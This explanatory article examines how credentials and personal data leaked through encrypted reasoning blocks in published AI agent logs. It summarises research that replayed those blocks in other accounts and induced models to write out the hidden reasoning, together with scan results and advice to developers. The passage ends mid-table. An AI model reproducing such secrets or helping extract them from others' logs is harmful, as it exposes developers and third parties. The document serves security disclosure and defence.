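# Risks for developers who published AI agent logs containing encrypted reasoning

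## What is in an agent log, and why did encryption not protect it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, reading files and using other tools. The software around the model usually saves an agent log of each session, which researchers also call a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. Developers publish many of these logs. Logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models often include long encrypted strings next to the readable conversation. These strings contain the model's hidden reasoning, the step-by-step text it generates before it answers or acts.

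Publishers could not read the strings, and most had little reason to think anyone else could. On 10 August 2026, researchers from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the security company Snyk and several other organisations described how they had recovered hidden reasoning from logs that other people had posted (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). They found personal data and credentials in it. A credential is anything that grants access to a system, such as a password, access token, private key or API key (the string a program uses to identify itself to an online service).

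### What a log contains

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves its sessions on the developer's disk as JSON text files. The entry below is invented and simpler than a real one, but its reasoning block follows the layout in Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation.

```json
{
  "step": 14,
  "content": [
    { "type": "tool_result",
      "content": "BACKUP_HOST=10.0.0.12  BACKUP_TOKEN=[REMOVED]" },
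    { "type": "thinking",
      "thinking": "",
      "signature": "EqwHCkYICxgCKkB3v0Xn..." },
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "The backup token expired in June. I'll look for the script that renews it." },
    { "type": "tool_use",
      "name": "run_command",
      "input": { "command": "grep -rn renew_token scripts/" } }
  ]
}
```

The `tool_result` item is the content of a settings file that the agent opened. The publisher has since replaced the token in it with the word REMOVED. This item, the model's remark and the search command that follows are part of the visible history, which is the part of a log that a person can read. The `thinking` item is the reasoning block. Its readable field is empty, and the full reasoning is encrypted in the `signature` field, which in a real log is hundreds or thousands of characters long. The model had already received the token when it generated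 this block, so it may have repeated the token there. The publisher cannot check whether it did, and can remove the token only by removing the whole block.

OpenAI's blocks instead keep the encrypted text in a field named `encrypted_content`. The programmer Willison (2026) gives an example in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Anthropic's models sometimes return a `redacted_thinking` block, with the encrypted text in a field named `data`. On some Claude models, the readable field holds a summary instead of being empty. A separate model writes this summary, which is a poor guide to what the block contains. The reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered was roughly five times as long as the summaries.

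Developers who open these files tend to be surprised. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, one developer describes looking for the model's reasoning in saved sessions and finding a 600-character signature but no text. Another, who posts on the Japanese programming site Qiita as jqit_suwa, counted the reasoning blocks on a single Windows machine on 25 August 2026. Of the 91 log files, which totaled 315 MB, 73 contained reasoning blocks. The 5,419 blocks took up 19.6 MB, about 6% of the total. The median block was 1,868 characters long, enough for perhaps two hundred words of reasoning, and the largest was 318,492 characters, enough for a short book.

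People publish logs for reasons that have little to do with the reasoning blocks, which are included because they are in the same file. Researchers release raw sessions so that others can check their results. Panfilov and colleagues give the example of PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can do part of the work of training a language model. Long runs are also expensive to repeat, and a published log lets somebody else continue a run from where it stopped. The reasoning blocks are useful in that case. Developers also attach logs to bug reports to show what went wrong. Others publish logs by accident. If a project keeps the agent's files inside its own folder, a developer can easily commit them to a public GitHub repository along with the code. jqit_suwa checked for this and found no log files under version control, but attributed the result to luck, since a second machine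 with different settings could have had a different result.

### Why providers hide the reasoning and then hand it back

The main motive for encrypting reasoning is commercial. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says the company does it to hinder unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs without the developer's permission. Reasoning exposes every step that led to a final answer, and a competitor can train a model to imitate those steps. An experiment by Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, cited by Panfilov and colleagues, gives some idea of how much this helps. A small model solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems when trained on answers alone, and 76.0% when trained on approximate reconstructions of another model's reasoning.

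The second reason to hide the reasoning is safety. A model may work through harmful material in its reasoning that it leaves out of the answer, and hiding the reasoning keeps that material from the user. Both reasons are about keeping the customer from reading the text rather than keeping the customer's secrets from other people, which probably partly explains the design.

The provider sends the hidden reasoning to the developer because the model needs it again to continue after using a tool. In the invented entry above, the model outputs a search command and then stops. The developer's software runs the command on the developer's machine and sends the output to the provider in a new request. In the simplest way of using these services, the provider's server keeps nothing between requests, so the new request has to contain the entire session so far, including the reasoning that led to the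 command. To keep that reasoning hidden, the server encrypts it before sending it out with the reply. The developer's software returns the encrypted block unchanged with the next request, and the server decrypts it and gives the text to the model. Anthropic requires developers to return the blocks in this way whenever the model is in the middle of using a tool.

The provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers and send the developer only a reference number. That takes storage and makes the service more complicated, and some customers do not want it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. Encrypted reasoning exists for these customers and anyone else who has switched storage off, according to a passage of OpenAI's technical reference that a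 user quotes in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*. The promise to protect customers by storing nothing is therefore one reason the reasoning ended up on their disks, where it could easily be committed to a public repository.

### What the encryption covered and what it left out

Much of what outsiders know about the blocks comes from Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. He came across them in May 2026, when an error message mentioned a signature in a "thinking" block. Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, reports spending a weekend examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions. The encrypted part grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning the model did, and the server returned an error when Green altered any of it and sent it back. This is consistent with authenticated encryption, which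 prevents anyone without the key from reading the text or changing it undetected. Green found no digital signature in Anthropic's "signature" field, despite its name. Panfilov and colleagues did not break the cipher or obtain a key.

This kind of encryption leaves the length of a text visible. Green asked a model to reason at length if a secret bit was 1 and briefly if it was 0, and used the lengths to tell the 1s from the 0s in a secret number over 80 trials. This method requires a live conversation with a model that holds the secret. Someone with only a published log can learn from the lengths roughly how much the model reasoned at each step, but little else.

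The weakness was that the server did not check where a block had come from. Authenticated encryption can include such a check. The sender encrypts a message *M* under a key *K* and can add associated data *A*, which is not secret but is also protected against tampering. This produces a ciphertext *C* and a short tag *T*. Decryption with *K* succeeds only if *C*, *T* and *A* all match the values from encryption. Suppose the provider puts the customer's account number into *A*. On every later request, the server can fill in *A* from the account making the request. If a stranger copies the block out of a log and submits it from another account, *A* will differ and decryption will fail.

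Context binding ties a block to the user, session or model it came from, so that the server rejects it anywhere else. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the providers' blocks lacked it, because the encryption authenticated a block's content but not its origin. They see some benefit in leaving blocks unbound, since tying a block to its exact context makes it harder for a developer to switch to a cheaper model mid-session, branch a conversation or cut old material out of it. But they write that it is unclear why the providers left out something as simple as a user identifier, and they describe adding one as the easiest fix available.

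Green found by experiment that an unmodified block from one session worked in another session, and that a block from one account worked in a different account, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Green inferred that each company was probably using one global key for all users' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues extended the tests to Google and came to the same view. This remains an inference because, as of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme. The number of keys hardly matters to someone who has published a log, because the researchers directly observed the server accepting a block from a person's log in a stranger's session.

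Weak evidence suggests, however, that OpenAI has checked the origin of at least some blocks of encrypted reasoning, though possibly only after the August disclosure. Poixe, a company that passes its customers' requests to OpenAI through several accounts, warns of an error in which OpenAI's server rejects encrypted reasoning because the organisation's identifier does not match.

Even when the server accepted a foreign block, the model might ignore it, and in most of Green's trials the block had no visible effect. Occasionally, though, its contents leaked. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one account. Green then submitted the block containing that reasoning from a second account, in a new session, and the number appeared in the answer although nothing in that session called for it. Green tried hard to make this work reliably but failed. A model instructed not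 to reveal the data usually complied, even after the block had moved to another session. Green remained convinced that a reliable method existed, and published partly in the hope that somebody else would look for it.

### From Green's post to the press warnings

Green published the post on 29 May 2026, after reporting the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes. By Green's account, OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and the scripts Green sent in reply came too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in the replaying of blocks or in the leaks through length, but that it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that "the providers" had not acknowledged any security implications. That fits Anthropic's answer better than OpenAI's, and Green's account does not mention Google.

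Anthropic's answer was defensible given what anyone had demonstrated by then, and Green called it mostly "a fine decision". The post warns readers to keep their expectations of the result low. It also advises both companies to stop encrypted blocks from working across sessions and accounts before someone finds a use for the weakness.

Panfilov and colleagues found a way to read the encrypted reasoning within weeks. The server has to decrypt every block it accepts and show the text to a model, and the researchers showed that a model could be made to write the text out. They tested this in early July 2026 on models from all three providers and applied it to logs from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Before publishing on 10 August, they informed the three providers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face. All three providers acknowledged the report.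 The researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards, but that does not establish how far people whose logs were already public were helped.

From 29 May, anyone could read that a block taken from one account worked in another. The providers introduced countermeasures only after the researchers' report in the summer. In between, a reader with the same idea as Panfilov and colleagues could have tried it on public logs.

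News of the paper spread in technical circles first. On 11 August, Green added a note to the May post saying that a group of European researchers had turned it into a working attack, and Willison wrote about the paper the same day. On 17 August, the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp warned developers who had published logs in the past to take care, in the headline of *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* (2026). On 8 September, Schneier (2026) posted the paper's abstract on a long-running security blog, with no further comment, under the title *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*.

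### How accurate the recovered text was

Recovered text poses a greater risk to the publisher if it closely matches the hidden original than if it loosely paraphrases it, because a password must be exact to work. To measure how closely their output followed the original, the researchers used the providers' billing data. Providers charge for reasoning by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and report the count to the customer even though the text stays hidden. Dividing the number of recovered tokens by the number billed shows whether the recovered text has the right length.

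Panfilov and colleagues ran this check on 120 programming contest problems for each model. Co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner reports a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers in his summary for Snyk. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. He even writes that one can treat the recovered text as the original.

That is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers acknowledge that they had no original text to compare with, so they could not verify the output word for word. Equal length is good evidence against large omissions and summarising, but much weaker evidence that every character is correct, and a single wrong character makes an API key useless. Contest problems also contain no credentials, so the test did not measure how accurately long random strings are reproduced.

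The public logs offer a better check on this point, because most of the sensitive items that the researchers recovered from real users' reasoning also appeared in the visible history of the same logs. A model given only the block would have had almost no chance of inventing a matching key or password. A publisher should therefore assume that a credential in a reasoning block could be recovered intact, even if the length figures cannot establish this for any particular credential.

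## What did the scan of public logs find?

Panfilov and colleagues found at least one sensitive item in the hidden reasoning of 328 of the 6,708 public logs they decoded, or 4.9%. Logs of people's real work yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 130 personal names, among other things. The scan is good evidence that secrets end up in published reasoning blocks, but it gives a much rougher estimate of how often this happens, because language models did the labelling and the researchers did not sample the logs randomly.

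### How the scan worked

The researchers collected logs from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained reasoning blocks from Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Decoding the blocks gave 315,320 pieces of reasoning, an average of 47 per log, which is about what one would expect from ordinary coding sessions. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 45.6 tool calls per session in a large dataset of agent sessions on GitHub, and an agent that reasons before most of its tool calls would produce a similar number of blocks.

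The results probably don't cover Gemini. In the paper's appendix, Panfilov and colleagues attribute 237,209 blocks to GPT models and 78,111 to Claude models, which already add up to the total of 315,320. The low rates below therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who published Gemini logs, which were just as readable.

There was too much text to read by hand, so the researchers had language models sort it, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. They first used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to list every potentially sensitive value in each block of reasoning, under headings such as password, email address and file path. They designed this step to miss as little as possible, accepting many false alarms. It flagged 76,778 items in 27,165 blocks. Many of these items were placeholders such as `sk-xxxx`, or names of settings without their values.

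A model then checked each flagged item, along with some of the surrounding reasoning, to remove false alarms. It used the form of the value to determine whether the item was a real credential or real personal data. An API key counted if it matched some service's format and its characters looked random. A password counted if it was a specific string for logging in to a named service or device. The check passed 2,194 items, fewer than 3% of those flagged.

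Many of these were repeats. Removing them left 941 distinct items, which the researchers call artifacts. 704 of the artifacts came from logs of users' real work. The others came from benchmark runs, in which an agent works through test tasks that often contain invented personal data.

### How often a log leaked

The 2,194 items were in 1,028 blocks, which is 0.3% of all blocks. The share of logs that leaked, 4.9%, is 15 times as high because a log counts as leaking if any of its blocks leaks, and the average log has 47 blocks.

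The 1,028 blocks were concentrated in 328 logs, roughly three in each. If each block had been in a different log, about 15% of the logs would have leaked, and the gap would be even wider. The blocks are probably concentrated because an agent that has opened a file containing a password comes back to that password in later steps. The checking step accepted 330 mentions but only 72 different passwords, which fits this explanation.

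People publish whole logs, so the rate per log, 4.9%, is the more useful of the two, but it is an average over sessions of very different lengths. The model has many more chances to repeat a secret in a session with several hundred reasoning blocks than in one with ten, so 4.9% is probably too low for the long session and too high for the short one.

Both rates also include benchmark runs. The researchers give no separate rate for genuine user sessions, and none for credentials alone.

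### What the items were

The published totals differ but can be reconciled using the appendix. The abstract gives 367 personal items and 182 credentials, while other passages give 912 or 704 artifacts.

| Kind of item | All logs | Genuine user sessions | Breakdown for genuine user sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 130 names, 36 postal addresses, 30 emails, 4 phone numbers, 3 dates of birth, 1 government ID |
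| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 279 file or repository paths, 32 web addresses, 17 account identifiers, 14 internal identifiers, 6 IP addresses, 3 session identifiers |
| Other | 29 | 23 | not specified |
| Total | 941 | 704 | |

The abstract's figures are the first two numbers in the "All logs" column. Adding the 363 technical identifiers gives 912, and adding the 29 items under "Other" gives 941.

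The abstract's figures overstate the harm to real people because they include fictional data from benchmark runs. In ClawBench, a benchmark that tests agents on browser tasks such as booking a flight, the agent receives the personal details of a fictional man called Alex Green, including a passport and a payment card. When the researchers exclude benchmark runs, all nine payment cards drop out of the count, along with six of the seven government ID numbers and 44% of the personal items overall. In their introduction, the researchers still describe the 367 and the 182 as "real data leaks". The smaller figures could be slightly too low, because people who run benchmarks sometimes use their own API keys, and excluding those runs also excludes any real keys they exposed.

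More than half of the 704 artifacts are neither credentials nor the names and addresses that the researchers highlight in the main text. Most of these are file or repository paths, which usually reveal little more than a user name, a project name or a server's layout. That information may help an attacker who already has another way in. Web addresses and account identifiers are similar, although a session identifier can let a stranger into an account if the session is still open. The 126 credentials, 18% of the total, matter most for developers.

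Some of the personal data belonged to people other than the person who published the log. One excerpt in the appendix lists people by name next to hair treatments, prices and commissions. They were apparently customers of a salon whose accounts the agent was working on, and they probably did not know the log existed. Another excerpt contains a complete database address with the user name, password and server.

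### The chance of a leak across several logs

Suppose someone has published 20 logs, and each had a 4.9% chance of leaking, regardless of the others. Each log would then have a 95.1% chance of being clean. The chance that all 20 were clean would be 0.951²⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. The same calculation gives 22% for five logs and 92% for fifty.

One developer's logs resemble each other because they tend to come from the same few projects, with the same settings files and the same habits. A developer whose agent reads a password file at the start of every session may leak secrets in nearly every log, while one who works only on open-source code that needs no keys may never leak any.

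The result depends heavily on how leaks are spread across developers. If one developer in ten leaks in half of their logs and the other nine never leak, the average rate per log is 5%, almost the same as in the scan. Yet only about 10% of developers with 20 logs would have a leak. If 4.9% is the right average, 63% is therefore close to the highest possible risk for a randomly chosen developer with 20 logs, and the true figure could be far lower. Any one person's risk may be near zero or near certainty, and what the agent could read during those sessions is a better guide to it than the calculation.

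A "leak" in this calculation can also be something minor or a detail belonging to Alex Green, so the 63% is not the chance that a stranger could have read a working password.

### How reliable the counts are

The judges could have missed real values or counted ones that weren't real, and the researchers report no comparison with human reviewers. Several instructions for the checking step push the count up. The model was told to label a value real when it was unsure, and to count a whole group of values judged together if any one of them was real.

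The group rule may explain why file and repository paths are the largest category of artifacts, even though the instructions list file paths among the things to reject. The paths probably passed because they were in a group with something else. A dummy API key listed beside a real one could have passed in the same way. This would inflate the number of artifacts but not the number of leaking logs, since each group still needed one value that the model classified as real.

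Other features of the process lower the count. Any secret that Haiku missed in the flagging step was left out. Haiku flagged 27,165 blocks, but only 6,950 of them went through the checking step. The researchers don't explain the difference. They may have used a simpler filter to discard blocks that contained only harmless items. If they left the other 20,215 blocks unchecked for another reason, the 4.9% could be well below the real rate.

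The decoding itself is better supported, because ClawBench allows it to be checked against known facts. Alex Green's details are public, so the researchers could compare them with the reasoning they had decoded from 156 benchmark runs. The name and email address appeared in the decoded reasoning of both models they examined, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The password or session token appeared only in the decoded reasoning of Opus 4.7, but this may just be because GPT-5.5 never included it in its reasoning.

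The 4.9% is hard to apply elsewhere, more because of the choice of logs than because of the labelling. Panfilov and colleagues describe the scan as a preliminary, targeted demonstration of the risk and do not present it as an audit of all published logs. They took what they could find on two sites, and their mix of benchmark runs and real work may not match the mix across the internet. It is unclear from the design whether the rate is too high or too low for a typical developer.

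The collection was also small. Richards and colleagues gathered 635,886 sessions from public GitHub repositories, nearly a hundred times as many. GitHub ran those sessions on its own servers and displays their logs publicly, but Richards and colleagues do not report whether the logs contain encrypted reasoning. SWE-chat, an earlier dataset they describe, is a closer comparison. It has logs of nearly 18,000 conversations from developers who installed a logging tool and committed its records to their repositories. These two numbers make it very unlikely that the scan covered most public agent logs, though multiplying either one by 4.9% would be a mistake.

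### Whether the keys still worked

Panfilov and colleagues do not report testing whether the recovered keys worked. Their instructions for the checking step told the model to ignore any claim that a key was revoked, expired or only for testing. The paper therefore does not support describing the keys in general as live, as some coverage did. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces of frontier AI models* (2026), for example, said the data included "live OpenAI and Anthropic API tokens". Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* counted a secret as live only if it successfully logged in to its service.

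The confusion may have begun with the researchers' own use of the word "live". Their paper applies it to one example, in which an agent lists the API keys it has to remove from a project. In the summary that Panfilov and colleagues published through Snyk, a caption refers to "a live database URL". A decoded sample further down contrasts "the live DB" with a local one, so there the word seems to mean the database in everyday use.

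The 62 API keys are strings that a language model classified as real keys. Many of them probably worked when the agents wrote them down, since developers were using them for real tasks at the time. Some probably still worked in July 2026, but nobody has published a count. There is a good reason not to test them, since trying a stranger's key means logging in to that person's account.

TechTalks describes the 64 artifacts missing from the visible history as credentials, but only 16 were. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), puts the number of exposed private artifacts in the thousands, which is true only if every repetition of the same item counts separately.

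### What the researchers did with the data

Panfilov and colleagues worked on the recovered text in an isolated environment and report deleting the secrets as soon as the automated labelling and counting were complete. The deletion was not quite total, because the appendix still contains nine excerpts from real sessions, with parts of the sensitive values masked.

Deleting the secrets was the right choice for the people they belonged to, because it left one fewer copy to worry about. But the researchers probably can't find out now which keys worked, or tell a developer exactly what they recovered from a particular log. A developer who wants to know has to start from what the agent had access to.

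### Why private logs may contain more

The researchers expect the problem to be worse in unpublished logs. They reason that transcripts from a developer's own machine or a company's running services are more likely to involve sensitive information than logs that someone chose to release. Panfilov and colleagues add in the Snyk summary that teams whose agents work on production systems face a much higher risk than one would estimate from the public logs.

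Private logs may well contain more secrets per session than public ones, because people who publish a log on purpose have usually decided that it looks harmless, and many clean it first. This is an assumption, since the researchers scanned no private logs. A private log may still be safer, because an outsider has to get hold of the file before reading it.

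## How do secrets get into reasoning when the visible text looks clean?

While reasoning, an agent can repeat any secret it has read, whether from a file, a command's output, the user or notes from an earlier session. If the publisher later deletes the secret from the readable text, the copy in the reasoning block stays. In genuine user sessions, Panfilov and colleagues found 64 items, 16 of them credentials, that were in the reasoning but nowhere in the visible history.

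### Files, tool results and pasted keys

Most secrets probably enter the reasoning during ordinary work. An agent that needs a database opens the project's settings file, often called `.env`, and may write out the values in its reasoning as it plans its next step. In one excerpt from the appendix of the August paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex repeated the user names and passwords of two databases while deciding whether to write them into a `.env` file. In another, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drafted a database command and wrote that the password needed quotation marks because of its punctuation.

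An agent may read a file containing secrets even if the developer never pointed it there. Researchers at York University and the University of Calgary collected 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems with AI coding tools (summarised in Japanese by studio pahoo, 2026, in *「秘密は隠しきれない」AI開発環境の危うさ*). Of the 194 posts about privacy, 23.7% described agents reading passwords, settings or personal data without being told to. In a typical case, the agent decided that it needed database credentials and looked for the `.env` file. These are developers' own accounts, and the researchers tried to reproduce only some of them. The percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal sessions.

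Users also paste secrets into the chat themselves. When one user pasted an Anthropic API key, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced reasoning that described the danger and included the whole key, followed by "I should NOT repeat the key in my response." A publisher who read only the reply would not have known that the reasoning block contained a second copy.

### Notes from earlier sessions

Some agents save notes and load them at the start of later sessions. If the new log doesn't include those notes, a value from them could appear in the reasoning even though the user never typed it and the agent never opened a file containing it. Panfilov and colleagues give this as one of two possible explanations for the 64 hidden items. The other is that publishers had cleaned the readable text.

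Secrets could plausibly enter the reasoning from memory, but none of the published excerpts clearly shows one that came from memory alone. Only one excerpt mentions memory. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 recalls a server's address "per memory" while working out which of two databases a program will connect to. But all six IP addresses that the researchers counted in genuine user sessions also appeared in the visible history, so this one probably did too.

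### Cleaning up a log

Cleaning the readable text by hand leaves the reasoning blocks unchanged, and asking the agent to do it can add more copies of the secrets to those blocks. Panfilov and colleagues describe this request as a recurring trigger. When a user asks the agent to anonymise or clean up the session, the model reviews the history in its hidden reasoning and restates the values it has to remove. They don't report how many of the leaks began this way. In their main example, GPT-5.2 Codex was preparing a repository for publication on GitHub, and its hidden reasoning listed the API keys that had to be removed first.

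The behaviour makes sense because a model has to specify a string exactly to replace it, but it can leave the publisher more exposed. Before the clean-up, the secrets may have been scattered over many blocks, or the model may never have repeated them. Afterwards, one block may contain all of them, possibly with a note of what each one is for.

The usual way of publishing logs could easily lead to such a request. In July 2026, before the study came out, Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* documentation invited developers to upload their raw session files. It warned that the files can include secrets and personal data, and told users to review and redact them first, but it did not mention encrypted reasoning. It also said the easiest way to upload the files was to ask the agent to do it. A developer following this advice might well ask the agent to review and redact the files too.

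The upload command in the Hugging Face instructions copies the agent's whole session folder, and the agent's software normally saves the clean-up session in that folder too. The upload could therefore include a new log whose reasoning lists everything the agent just removed from the old logs.

### Why scanners and manual review miss these secrets

A secret scanner searches text for patterns that look like credentials, or for particular secrets that the user supplies. In April, Willison released a scanner that searches for user-supplied secrets, intended for checking Claude Code transcripts before publication (*scan-for-secrets 0.1*, 2026). It looks for each secret as written and in common encodings, such as JSON escaping, which adds backslashes before some characters.

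A scanner can find an encoded secret because an encoding is a fixed public rule, so the scanner can apply it to the secret and search for the result. It can't do this with encryption, which depends on a key that only the provider has. Encryption also uses a nonce, a value that should be different for each block, so the same password produces different encrypted text every time. Searching for random-looking strings doesn't help either, because a block with a password in it looks just as random as one without.

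More thorough tools have the same limitation. badlogic's *pi-share-hf* describes a publishing tool that removes known secrets, rejects sessions containing phrases the user has forbidden, runs the TruffleHog scanner and then has a language model review what is left. fast-agent's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Session Export* describes a tool that uses a detection model to find private data in messages, tool results and reasoning summaries, but leaves non-text data unchanged. A log can pass all of these checks with a password still inside an encrypted reasoning block, unless the tool also deletes those blocks.

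A careful human reader does no better, since even a readable summary of the reasoning may leave the password out.

### An invented session, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website has stopped updating. The project's settings file contains a cloud key, a GitHub token and a database address that includes the password. The developer wants to publish the log afterwards.

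| Step | Secrets in the readable text | Secrets in the reasoning blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens the settings file. | All three | None |
| 2. The agent plans a test of the database connection. | All three | Database address |
| 3. The developer asks the agent to clean the log, and the agent plans the replacements. | All three | All three, in one list |
| 4. The agent replaces the values in the log. | All three, but only in the replacement command itself | All three |
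| 5. A scanner flags that command, and the developer deletes it. | None | All three |
| 6. The developer scans the log again, reads it through and publishes it. | None | All three |

The list in step 3 resembles a masked example that Panfilov and colleagues published through Snyk. In that example, the model lists replacements for an Amazon cloud key, a GitHub token and a database address before uploading code, then writes that it should not repeat them in its reply.

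In step 5, the scanner catches a mistake the developer could easily have missed. But the clean result in step 6 applies only to the readable text. If the developer had cleaned the log by hand, the reasoning would have contained only the database address, because the request to the agent added the other two secrets. Deleting the reasoning blocks before publication would have removed all three.

### How many secrets were only in the reasoning

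The 64 hidden items are 9% of the 704 artifacts from genuine user sessions. Panfilov and colleagues list 11 API keys, 3 access tokens, 2 passwords, 13 pieces of personal information and 24 file or repository paths among them. The remaining 11 were mostly web addresses, identifiers and unclassified items.

Of the 62 API keys found, 11 appeared only in the reasoning, about twice the rate for artifacts in general. People probably remove API keys from the readable text more often than other secrets, because publishers may look for them first and scanners recognise many of them easily. Eleven keys are too few to be confident of this.

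Some of the 64 may not have been hidden. The researchers don't describe how they compared the decoded reasoning with the visible history. If they required an exact match, a key decoded with one wrong character or a file path the model had shortened would count as hidden, even if the correct key or full path was visible.

The other 640 artifacts, including 110 of the 126 credentials, were also in the readable text. Their publishers had either not looked for secrets or missed them, though a scanner might have caught many of the credentials. Anyone who downloaded the logs could have found the artifacts with an ordinary text search, so the encryption flaw made little difference to these publishers, and fixing it does not remove the readable copies.

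The count of 640 also doesn't cover every sensitive item in the readable text. The researchers started from the reasoning, so they did not count secrets that the model read but never repeated there, like the cloud key in step 2 of the invented session.

The hidden share was only 9% partly because so many publishers had left secrets in the readable text, so the figure doesn't show that cleaning that text usually works. If every publisher had cleaned the readable text perfectly but kept the encrypted blocks, the hidden share would have been 100%. Panfilov and colleagues make the same point about the API keys, noting that all 62 would still have been exposed.

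### Evidence from models with readable reasoning

Researchers had already observed models repeating private data in reasoning that anyone could read. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. (Tommaso Green is not Matthew Green, the cryptographer who examined the encrypted blocks.) They gave each model an invented person's profile and a situation, such as booking a restaurant, and asked whether it should share one item from the profile. Combining 20 profiles of 26 items each with 8 situations produced 4,160 prompts. The researchers instructed the models to write placeholders such as `<name>` in their reasoning instead of the real values.

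The models mostly ignored this instruction. Green and colleagues report results for eight reasoning models, and private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model. For six of the eight, the figure was close to half. The models that used any placeholders usually did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 used them most often, in about 5% of cases.

The team also examined 100 of the leaks in the reasoning by hand and classified about three quarters as simple recollection. For example, when the model was asked whether to share a person's age, it would write down the age before considering the question. They compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant. Asking a model to remove every password from a log may well have the same effect, since the request directs it to the passwords.

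When Green and colleagues made three of the models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points on average, while the privacy scores for the models' answers improved by about 10 points. An answer that reveals no private data is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning behind it contains none.

Two 2026 papers also found secrets in models' reasoning that were missing from their answers. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been given a password and confidential information to protect. One model, Qwen 3 14B, scored 99.9% for keeping secrets out of its answers but only 11.8% for keeping them out of its reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested four families of reasoning models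 with invented personal records in their instructions. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. One small model, Olmo 3 7B Think, repeated protected records in up to 32% of replies even when the question had nothing to do with personal data.

These rates are far higher than the 0.3% of blocks that leaked in the August scan. They don't apply to ordinary logs, because the tests gave the model private data every time and often asked about it directly, whereas most steps in a coding session involve no secrets. The three studies also used only open models. They are good evidence that reasoning models commonly repeat private data, but the evidence that Claude and GPT models do so in real work comes from the scan.

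The evidence is mixed on whether telling a model to keep secrets out of its reasoning helps. Otroshi Shahreza found no significant reduction in hidden leaks for any model. Das, Chintha, Girmal and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, found that instructions worked well for the most capable models they tested, while weaker ones needed extra training. When Puerto and colleagues trained Qwen 3 14B to keep its reasoning private, its score for private reasoning rose from 11.8% to 90%, but the share of mathematics problems it solved fell from 45% to 28%.

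Only the provider can train a closed model this way. A developer can still add the instruction, which may help, but cannot check whether the model followed it.

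## Which developers were exposed, and has anyone been harmed?

Developers can't look inside a reasoning block, but they can usually work out whether a log put them at risk. A log could leak secrets through its reasoning blocks only if all of these were true:

1. A model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google generated the reasoning.
2. The file still contained the reasoning blocks.
3. Somebody else could get hold of the file.
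4. The agent had seen something sensitive.

Panfilov and colleagues mention no theft by anyone outside their team, though such a theft would be hard to detect. Attackers used credentials from agent logs in the autumn of 2026, but those credentials were apparently in readable text.

### Which logs were exposed

A log's age gave little protection, because the researchers' method worked on older models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 series as well as on recent ones. Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Compatibility tests from July 2026 suggest that the method would not have worked on its encrypted reasoning blocks, but they don't prove that the blocks were safe. Logs from open models such as Qwen usually store reasoning as ordinary text. This text can also contain secrets, but publishers can read it and search it with a scanner.

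Whether a file still contains reasoning blocks depends on the software that saved it. Programs keep the encrypted text in fields named `signature`, `encrypted_content` or `data`, and some use `thinkingSignature`. A log viewer that cuts off long strings leaves no blocks a stranger could use, because the server rejects altered ones.

Anyone with an ordinary customer account at the provider could have tried the method, so the main obstacle was getting a log file. Some developers unintentionally made their logs easy to get. In one excerpt from the study's appendix, a user asked GPT-5.3-Codex to commit all the changes in a project, and a script that runs before each commit added the agent's session logs. The agent noticed them and considered that the change might be large, but left them in because the user had asked for everything. That may be how this log became public.

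The last condition is about what the agent saw because a developer can often reconstruct that, while only the decoded block would show what the agent repeated. This makes the condition cautious, since many agents that read a password never repeat it, and the scan found a sensitive item in only 4.9% of logs.

| What the developer shared | Exposed through reasoning blocks? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Raw session files in a public repository | Yes, if the agent saw secrets | The blocks are in the same files as the conversation |
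| A research dataset of raw sessions | Yes, if the agents saw real secrets | The test data may be invented, but the researchers' own API keys are real |
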